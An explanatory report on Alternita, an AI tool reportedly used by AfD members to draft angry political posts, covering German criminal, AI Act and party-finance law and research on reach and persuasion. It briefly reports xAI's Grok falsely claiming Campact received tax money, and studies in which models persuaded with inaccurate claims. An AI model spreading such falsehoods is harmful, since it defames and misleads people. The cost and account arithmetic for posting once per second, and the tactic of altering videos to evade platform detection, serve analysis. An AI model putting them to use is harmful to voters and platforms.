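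The posts quoted from Correctiv's tests were probably lawful. A "citizenship moratorium" is a demand for a change in the law, and "rainbow dictatorship" is polemic against a political movement. The demand for "immediate and comprehensive remigration" is closer to the limit, but in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned convictions over posters in Augsburg that had called for foreigners to be sent back. It held that such a demand does not by itself attack foreigners' human dignity. Criminal courts must also rule out the harmless readings of an ambiguous statement before they convict anyone for it, so the vagueness of "remigration" gives the person who posts it some legal protection.

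A political demand can conflict with the constitution without being a crime. In June 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that Martin Sellner's concept of remigration violates human dignity because it treats citizens with immigrant roots as second-class. In the same judgment, it lifted the government's ban on the magazine Compact, which had promoted the concept. Posts from Alternita could become evidence in proceedings to ban the AfD even if no prosecutor could charge their authors.

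If Alternita had repeated Holocaust denial from the neo-Nazi material, publishing the result would be a crime regardless of which software wrote it.

A language model can't commit a crime under German law, so prosecutors would look at the person who published the post. Incitement requires intent, but recognising that the post might be criminal and accepting this is enough. A member who noticed a problematic passage, hesitated and posted it anyway may therefore have acted with intent, but one who overlooked it did not.

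The regional court in Halle fined Björn Höcke in May 2024 for using "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany"), a slogan of the Nazi party's SA. Höcke, a former history teacher, said he hadn't known its origin, but the court didn't believe him. A court might be more likely to believe a twenty-year-old party member who had copied the slogan from an AI-written draft.

Civil law is stricter. Someone defamed by a post can have it removed even if the publisher never noticed the false claim, and can seek damages if the publisher was careless. A publisher who hadn't read the text properly would find it hard to argue that they had been careful, and blaming the software is unlikely to help. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok had falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received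 tax money.

Alternita's operators would not automatically be guilty because the member was. A court could convict them of aiding incitement only if they knowingly helped with it, and merely supplying a writing tool isn't enough. The case against them would be much stronger if they had given the tool standing instructions to express hatred of a particular group.

### A skimmed post with a burning flag

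Suppose a volunteer runs the Facebook page of a local AfD branch. On 5 December 2026, the volunteer uploads an article about plans for a Pride parade to Alternita. It returns a sixty-word text claiming that the town council takes orders from a "rainbow lobby", and a realistic picture of a rainbow flag burning outside the town hall. The volunteer glances at the text for five seconds and publishes both without a label.

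The company behind Alternita is required to put machine-readable marks on the text and the picture. The volunteer's five seconds don't change that duty, because it belongs to the provider.

The picture probably needs a visible label as well. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the legal definition of a deepfake covers AI-made pictures of real places, objects and events, as well as people, that viewers would wrongly take for genuine. The town hall exists, and residents could believe that somebody had burned a flag there. Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explained, based on the draft guidelines, that the resemblance doesn't have to be exact. An obvious cartoon would not be a deepfake, and a flag burning against a plain black background probably wouldn't be either. If the picture were evidently satire, the branch would still have to disclose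 that it was made with AI, but could do so less prominently. Muñoz and Laumann expected the special treatment of satirical and creative works to become a way around the duty.

Whether the text needs a label depends largely on whether the volunteer's five-second glance counts as human review. The branch has editorial responsibility for its page, so it meets one of the exception's two conditions. It would say the glance meets the other, but the Act requires a "process" of review or editorial control, which suggests more than looking at the screen before pressing a button. If a glance were enough, the labelling duty would apply to almost nothing except fully automatic posts. It would be safer for the branch to have somebody compare the draft with the article and record who did it.

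The burning rainbow flag isn't a crime in itself, because it isn't a state symbol. German law protects the flags of Germany, its states, the EU and foreign countries against certain kinds of abuse. The claim about the lobby is crude opinion. If the text also urged readers to attack the parade, prosecutors could investigate incitement and would ask what the volunteer had noticed in those five seconds.

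Facebook could leave the post up, since a missing AI label doesn't make the platform responsible for the picture. The European Commission doesn't count a platform as a deployer when it only spreads other people's material. If Alternita had published the same post by itself, the branch couldn't rely on human review, and the text would almost certainly need a label.

### What the party must declare about the company

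Germany's Political Parties Act requires parties to publish annual accounts of their income, spending and assets. The accounts must list the name, registered office and results of each company in which the party holds shares. If the AfD owns the firm behind Alternita, the firm should appear there. The accounts for 2026 are due by the end of September 2027, and the Bundestag then publishes them. A company owned privately by board members would not have to be listed.

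If such a company, or another outside backer, gave the AfD software or services for free or well below the usual price, the difference could count as a donation. Parties must name anyone who gives more than €10,000 in a year, and they may accept only small sums from most donors outside the EU. The Act exempts work that members usually do for free, which would cover the Greens' volunteers who work on the Grünerator but not a commercial supplier.

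In 2019 the Bundestag's administration imposed penalties of about €400,000 on the AfD over advertising that the Swiss agency Goal AG had supplied for two of the party's politicians, which the administration treated as illegal donations. Nobody has reported anything similar about Alternita, and a party may legally own a software company.

The accounting is more complicated because Weidel leads both the AfD and its group in the Bundestag. The group receives public money that it may not spend on party work. If its staff used Alternita to write campaign posts for her channels, the group could be paying for part of the party's campaign.

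### Who would have to act

Several authorities would share enforcement. The federal government's bill to implement the AI Act gives the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. It also coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act in Germany, while the European Commission supervises the largest social networks. The states' media authorities enforce the rule on automated accounts and the law protecting minors, which the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg used against the AfD's campaign video. Public prosecutors handle incitement and can act without a complaint from a victim. The president of the Bundestag examines the parties' financial accounts.

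None of these authorities is publicly known to have opened a case about Alternita, and there are no reports of a formal complaint or a parliamentary question about it. The AfD has instead asked about Correctiv's public funding, in *Kampf gegen Desinformation sowie Fördermittelverwendung und Bundesförderung von CORRECTIV* (Renner, Frömming and colleagues, 2026).

The lack of action isn't surprising, since an authority would need a recent post that a member published and evidence that Alternita produced it.

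### Should the rules be stricter?

The AfD treats state action on online speech as a censorship issue. In March 2026, von Storch, Springer and colleagues submitted *Digitale Diplomatie und Debatten über mögliche Zensur*, a long parliamentary question about AI's effects on public communication. It opens with a study by the group Liber-net that covers more than 330 organisations, including state bodies, charities and universities.

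A law against posts that make people angry would raise a constitutional problem, whether or not one shares the AfD's view of these organisations. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects opinions even when they are unfair or offensive, and the Federal Constitutional Court protects them especially firmly in election campaigns. In 1982 the court sided with a politician who had called the conservative CSU "the NPD of Europe", a reference to a far-right party. The law would also cover much ordinary campaigning. Opposition parties would probably suffer most, since they have more reason than a government to tell voters that things are going badly.

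The Basic Law also contains a "party privilege". Until the Constitutional Court bans a party, the state may not disadvantage it for being hostile to the constitution, so Parliament couldn't ban only the AfD from using AI tools. Parliament could require all parties to label AI material, but the AfD might still object to a federal agency deciding whether an opposition party's volunteers had read their posts carefully enough.

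The case for stricter rules is based on material that is harmful but legal. The communication researchers Rieger and Haim argue that generative AI increases the share of "borderline content", which has a comparatively strong effect on society but can hardly be restricted by law. They discuss new regulation as well as moderation and lower ranking by the networks. A tool for thousands of members could produce such content faster than prosecutors or courts can examine it, and elections go ahead even if an appeal is pending.

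Labels are the mildest option and the easiest to reconcile with the party privilege, because they don't change the message. But they may achieve little. Muñoz and Laumann thought that a label does little to counter the emotional effect of a video like the Brandenburg AfD's. If every party drafts its posts with AI, labeling them all would hardly help voters decide which ones to distrust.

Rules against hidden automation and undeclared funding are easier to justify than rules against angry posts, because an authority can check whether software controls an account or who paid for it without judging the party's opinions. Germany already has rules on both automation and funding, so a reform could start by giving the authorities better access to evidence. For example, the law could require parties to declare which AI tools they supply to members and whether those tools can publish without a person's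 approval.

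## Do AI-written posts meant to anger people spread further or change votes?

Nobody has published a measurement of how far Alternita's posts spread or whether they changed a vote. Research on other posts suggests that AI makes them very cheap to produce, that some feeds show angry posts to more people, and that a single short post changes few minds. Publishing more posts doesn't necessarily reach more people, and those it does reach may have already decided how to vote.

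### What one post per second would cost

Markus Beckedahl warned that Alternita could become a "bot army" posting once per second. No report shows the platform doing this or running any automated accounts, though the posting rate is specific enough to check.

At one post per second, Beckedahl's bots would publish 86,400 posts a day. That is roughly 130 times the AfD's output on Facebook before the 2025 federal election, when Democracy Reporting International counted about 670 posts a day from the party's official accounts. It is also far more than the up to 2,000 original posts a day that the AfD and its supporters could produce on TikTok, according to research from January 2025 cited in *How the Far-Right and Far-Left Went Viral on German TikTok* (Šlerka, 2025).

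Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each request contains 3,000 tokens, enough for a news article, the standing instructions and some party positions. Suppose also that each answer contains 200 tokens, enough for a short post. A day's posts would then need about 259 million input tokens and 17 million output tokens. The table uses OpenAI's and Google Cloud's list prices from late 2026.

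| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Text of 86,400 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | about $35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | $0.25 | $1.50 | about $91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4 | $20 | about $1,380 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | about $3,460 |

Expensive models would waste money here, since cheap ones can write a passable sixty-word post. Some models reason before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. An extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per post would raise the daily bill for GPT-6 Luna to about $78. But the standing instructions are the same for every post, and both companies offer a large discount on repeated input.

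Pictures would cost much more than text. The cheapest image on Google Cloud's price list costs $0.034, so a different picture for every post would add about $2,900 a day. An operator could save most of this by reusing a few hundred pictures, but identical pictures make a network easy to spot.

Even so, a local branch could afford to generate the text. At $35 a day, it would cost less than $13,000 a year, and the party could produce millions of posts for the cost of one employee. Beckedahl's figure is therefore realistic, at least for the writing.

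### Getting the posts published

Publishing them is harder. X has long limited an account to 2,400 posts a day, including replies and reposts. Thirty-six accounts could therefore publish 86,400 a day, but each would have to post every 36 seconds, day and night, which no human does. If each account posted only ten times a day to look human, the operator would need 8,640 accounts. Each would need a login, a plausible profile and some followers, and software would have to keep them from behaving too similarly.

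The large social media platforms ban coordinated fake accounts, and TikTok has removed several networks that promoted the AfD. Šlerka reports that TikTok took down 46 accounts in February 2024 and another 42, with more than 127,000 followers in total, that September. Both networks were far smaller than one of 8,640 accounts would be. Larger networks may have gone undetected, although they are generally easier to detect.

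A party with willing supporters can spread its posts without bots. In 2024 a Telegram channel called TikTok-Guerilla, with about 2,000 followers, handed out videos promoting AfD candidates and explained how to alter them so that TikTok wouldn't recognise a coordinated campaign. Participants could win a Samsung phone. Šlerka, citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung, writes that the campaign brought the AfD politician Maximilian Krah more than 10 million views that summer, after TikTok had restricted the reach of his own account.

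Alternita would make the tedious part of such a campaign easy, because a language model can word the same message differently for every participant. If 5,000 members each published two posts a day, they would produce 10,000 posts a day without fake accounts. That is far fewer than one per second, but it is a more plausible use of the platform and much harder for a social network to prohibit.

More posts also mean more chances to go viral. Journalists at Die Zeit, whose analysis Šlerka cites, concluded that the AfD floods TikTok with simple videos in the hope that some will spread widely. If one post in 10,000 went viral, a party publishing 670 posts a day would have a viral post about every two weeks, while one publishing 86,400 would have eight or nine a day. In practice, each post's odds would fall as the number of posts rose, because they would compete for the same readers and social networks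 show less of what looks repetitive.

### Do feeds favour angry posts?

People share hostile posts more often even before a ranking system promotes them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed more than 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side was associated with 67% higher odds of the post being shared. This correlation is what one would expect if rage bait spreads further, although politicians may mention their opponents most when something newsworthy has happened, which could itself lead to more sharing.

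A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement should then favour the same material. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and compared the top posts in each user's ranked feed with those the user would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%.

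The ranking therefore gave angry posts an advantage, though a smaller one than the phrase "rage bait" might suggest. More than half of the political posts were angry even without the ranking. An angry post about migration competes with many others like it, and software that lets everyone write such posts would increase that competition. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the ranking selected for them, which suggests that people react to such posts without wanting more of them.

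*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension before the 2024 presidential election. A language model identified posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

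The researchers compared this effect, which took ten days, to roughly three years of ordinary change in American attitudes. However, they reordered people's whole feeds, which a party can't do. They also measured feelings towards a party, not votes, and a German voter who dislikes the Greens a little more has several parties to choose from besides the AfD.

A longer experiment found some effect on political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other side didn't change measurably. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had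 no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

The results from Meta's networks are different. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave tens of thousands of American Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. They spent less time on the networks, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The effect of ranking may differ between companies, so the X results may not apply to a local AfD branch's Facebook page. All four experiments and audits involved Americans, and the networks have changed their ranking since.

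### The AfD's audience on X and TikTok

The AfD outperformed the other German parties on X before the 2025 federal election, but almost all of its gain came from one account. DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) examined whether X had boosted the AfD after X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the party in December 2024. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worked with the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch to collect a year of posts by German politicians, with the likes, shares, comments and views of each.

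Alice Weidel's account had just under a million followers, almost twice as many as in late December. Her most successful post announced a live conversation with Musk and had more than 24 million views. The most-viewed post by Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had 2.2 million. The six most-viewed posts by German politicians since December were all Weidel's. All of them referred to Musk, and four were in English. When the researchers removed Weidel from the data, the AfD's lead disappeared.

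Many of the new readers probably couldn't vote in Germany. The researchers looked at accounts that had repeatedly shared the parties' most popular posts. Before the campaign, German-language accounts did 80% of the sharing of AfD posts and English-language accounts did 8%. During the campaign, the German-language share fell to just under 20% and the English-language share rose to almost 40%. No other party had a comparable shift. X's data doesn't show where an account's owner lives, but many of these accounts were associated with Trump's political movement.

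DFRLab and AlgorithmWatch found no evidence that X had systematically boosted AfD politicians beyond the effect of Musk's own reposts. They could have missed subtler changes, because outsiders can't see how X ranks posts and they had to infer visibility from public reaction counts. They also didn't study posts by ordinary supporters. They report that all AfD politicians' posts together had about 17,000 weekly views before Musk's endorsement and 145,000 after it, which looks wrong because a single post by Weidel in the second week had more than 15 million. The totals may use another unit, so the eightfold rise is less reliable than the comparisons between politicians.

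The main lesson for Alternita is that a post's sender can matter more than its text. The platform reportedly has a link to Weidel's channels, and a post it wrote for her could reach millions, but so could one she wrote herself. High view counts on her account would therefore be almost no evidence of the software's quality.

An experiment by the British organisation Global Witness suggests that the feeds play a stronger role. Before the same election, it created new accounts on TikTok, X and Instagram and classified the political posts that each network recommended from accounts they didn't follow. According to Šlerka, 78% of these posts on TikTok favoured the AfD, as did 64% on X. TikTok objected that the sample was small.

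Global Witness rejected the explanation that the AfD posts more than other parties. In 2025 the CDU and its leader had published 69% more than the AfD and its leader, and the Greens and their leader 24% more. But this comparison leaves out supporters, who produce much of the material that favours the AfD. With thousands of them posting, the party could dominate recommendations even if the ranking did not favour its posts. The experiment shows what a new user might see, but not how much of it is due to volume and how much to ranking.

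Heidi Reichinnek, a politician from the left-wing party Die Linke, gave an emotional speech in parliament after Merz had sought AfD votes for a plan on immigration. The TikTok video of her speech had more than 6 million views, far more than Weidel's most successful TikTok videos. Die Linke had been polling below 5%, the threshold for entering parliament, but won almost 9% of the vote. An angry post by a human can evidently spread very widely, though Merz's action may have caused both the views and the votes.

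### From reading a post to changing one's mind

Language models can change people's opinions, at least for a while. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models, covering 707 issues. In the main comparison, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by roughly ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

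The researchers also tested a written message of about 200 words. Conversations with one model were 41% more persuasive than the message, and conversations with another were 52% more persuasive. The message still had a considerable effect, which suggests that AI-written text can persuade people without a conversation.

That message still differs from a post made with Alternita in several ways. The participants were paid to read it, while someone on Facebook may look at a post for only two seconds. It was also about three times as long, and the models persuaded mainly by packing in facts and claims, many of them inaccurate in the most persuasive versions. A sixty-word post has room for one or two. Agreement with a statement about rents is also easier to change than a vote. And in a conversation, the model could respond to a person's doubts, which a post can't do.

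The results are more relevant to people who ask a chatbot about politics. Spielkamp (2026) made a similar point in *KI und Demokratie* two days before the Saxony-Anhalt election, writing that the debate about AI there was mostly about manipulation, although everyday use of AI also influences people and thus democracy.

Two studies of propaganda articles come closer to what Alternita does. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims. Agreement was 47% among people who read an original article from a covert foreign campaign, and nearly 44% among those who read a version written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The survey measured agreement immediately after reading, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

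In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from other media, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey of 880 American adults, the later articles were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. Alternita also turns existing articles into partisan text, so it might likewise let the AfD publish more without becoming less persuasive. But the survey provides little evidence about whether the extra articles influenced the site's actual readers, or how many readers it had.

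Research on ordinary campaign advertising is a better guide to what to expect at an election. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 American campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed the candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and had a smaller, statistically uncertain effect on voting intentions. Attack advertisements did not work markedly better than positive ones.

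A field experiment by Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) comes closest to testing a whole online campaign. It covered 2 million voters in five American states in 2020. Over eight months, a campaign against Donald Trump spent $8.9 million showing people in the treatment group an average of 754 advertisements each. Overall turnout didn't change. It rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people likely to support Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those likely to support Trump, but both differences were uncertain. The study used official turnout records, which don't show whom anyone voted for.

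No comparable field study of AI-written party posts is known from 2026 or earlier, but a rough calculation can show the scale of the possible effect. If 100,000 people in Saxony-Anhalt see a post, a fifth of them are undecided, and one in 200 of those undecided voters switches to the AfD, the party gains 100 votes, about a hundredth of one per cent of the votes in a state election. A hundred such posts would bring fewer than 10,000 votes, because many of the same people would see them and the easiest to persuade would already have switched.

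### The case for alarm and the case for doubt

apabiz (2026), a Berlin archive that documents the far right, takes the alarmed view. It argues that AI makes it easier to "flood" the information space and to destroy trust in facts and science, and singles out the AfD as a party that relies on AI-generated content. It also points to content farms, which mass-produce emotional posts because the networks pay for views. About a quarter of the top search results on TikTok contain AI-generated pictures, according to a figure it cites.

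The cost calculation supports the first part of this argument. A uniform message could add to the effect, since readers may take repetition as a sign that many people agree. The claim about trust is harder to test, because trust changes over years and for many reasons. Nobody has shown that party posts written with AI reduce trust more than party posts written by people.

The alarmed view is also about harms that studies of persuasion don't measure. A post about a "rainbow dictatorship" can frighten a queer teenager in a small town even if it changes no one's vote. Local politicians may leave office because of constant hostility.

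*Social-Media-Partei AfD?* (Fielitz, Sick and colleagues, 2024) gives the best German evidence for doubting that online posts change votes. The study, written for a foundation of the trade union IG Metall, examined the AfD's digital campaigns in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg in 2024 and concluded that the elections were not won or lost online. Much of the interaction took place within the far right, and the campaign reached a wider public mainly when established media picked up the party's provocations. Even the party's TikTok videos tended to suit older viewers, and many accounts looked amateurish.

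Brandenburg's AfD was the most active of the three state branches online, and its candidates invested the most in digital campaigning. Yet it won 29.2% of the vote, less than the Saxon branch, which did rather little online, and less than the Thuringian branch, the only one to come first. One would not expect this order if online activity decided elections, though three states are far too few for a statistical test and differ in many other ways. The Free Saxons, a small far-right party, built large networks on every platform but remained irrelevant at the polls.

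The sceptics' argument is weaker on mobilisation, because a party can gain from posts that only its supporters read if these persuade them to vote, donate or put up posters. Anger may be well suited to this. In 2025, the AfD encouraged supporters to bring two friends or relatives to the polling station and post a photo for a chance to win a T-shirt signed by Weidel. It is not known whether such appeals raised turnout.

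Fielitz and colleagues also warn that the public often overestimates the AfD's digital performance, and that this gives the party further momentum. The same could happen with Alternita. A report that describes it as an unstoppable propaganda machine would advertise it to members who had never heard of it. A provocative post that reaches 300 people on Facebook can also reach a million once a newspaper quotes it.

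### Why the Saxony-Anhalt election can't settle it

The AfD had already gained most of its support in Saxony-Anhalt before Alternita was publicly known. It won 20.8% in the state in 2021, and an Infratest dimap poll put it at 39% in September 2025, ten months before the platform's planned presentation in Erfurt. The party's record result in the state on 6 September 2026 came two months after Correctiv's report, but that timing alone doesn't show that the software helped.

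Other things changed at the same time. The CDU campaigned without Reiner Haseloff, who had become premier in 2011 and was well known throughout the state. His successor, Sven Schulze, was about to leave office by October, when *Grüne und SPD kritisieren Aussagen von Schulze zu Kooperation mit AfD scharf* (Gehring, 2026) reported his plan to decide case by case how to treat AfD motions. Voters also had views on the federal government, prices and migration, and other AI-generated propaganda was circulating before the vote.

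It isn't known whether AfD members in Saxony-Anhalt used the platform, or how much, so a good election result there wouldn't show that it helped. A poor result wouldn't have shown that the software failed either, since the AfD might have done worse without it.

Mecklenburg-Vorpommern voted two weeks later. The AfD now has 32 seats there, Köpsell reported, up from 14 after the 2021 election. But AfD members in both states may have had access to Alternita, so comparing the two results can't show what would have happened without it.

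### What comparison could show an effect

The most convincing test would be to give randomly chosen local branches access first. Saxony-Anhalt has roughly 200 municipalities. If branches in a random half of them had received Alternita before the election and the rest afterwards, the two groups would have differed on average only in their access. Researchers could have compared how much the AfD's vote changed in each group.

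Even that might have missed a real effect. Suppose changes in the AfD's vote vary between municipalities with a standard deviation of four percentage points. With 100 municipalities in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 4 × √(2/100), or about 0.57 points, so the margin of error would be about 1.1 points either way. An effect of half a point would be politically valuable but too small to distinguish from chance. Posts also cross municipal boundaries, so people in the comparison group would see some of them, which would reduce the measured difference.

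A test of reach would be much easier. Branches could prepare two posts about the same article, one written with Alternita and one by a member, and toss a coin to decide which to publish. After a few thousand posts, researchers could compare views and shares for the same pages and similar subjects. Averages could mislead them, because a handful of viral posts can outweigh all the others. A third version, written with Alternita but in a calm tone, would separate the effect of anger from the effect of AI.

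To test whether the posts change votes or opinions, researchers could show German voters an Alternita post, an ordinary AfD post or something unrelated, mixed into a realistic feed. They could ask about opinions and voting intentions immediately afterward and again a month later. This study would need only real posts and a sample large enough to detect a small effect, while the experiment with branches would also need the party's cooperation.

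The AfD could run the coin-toss test itself at almost no cost, as companies routinely do with their advertising. If it has, the results would be better evidence of Alternita's reach than any election so far.
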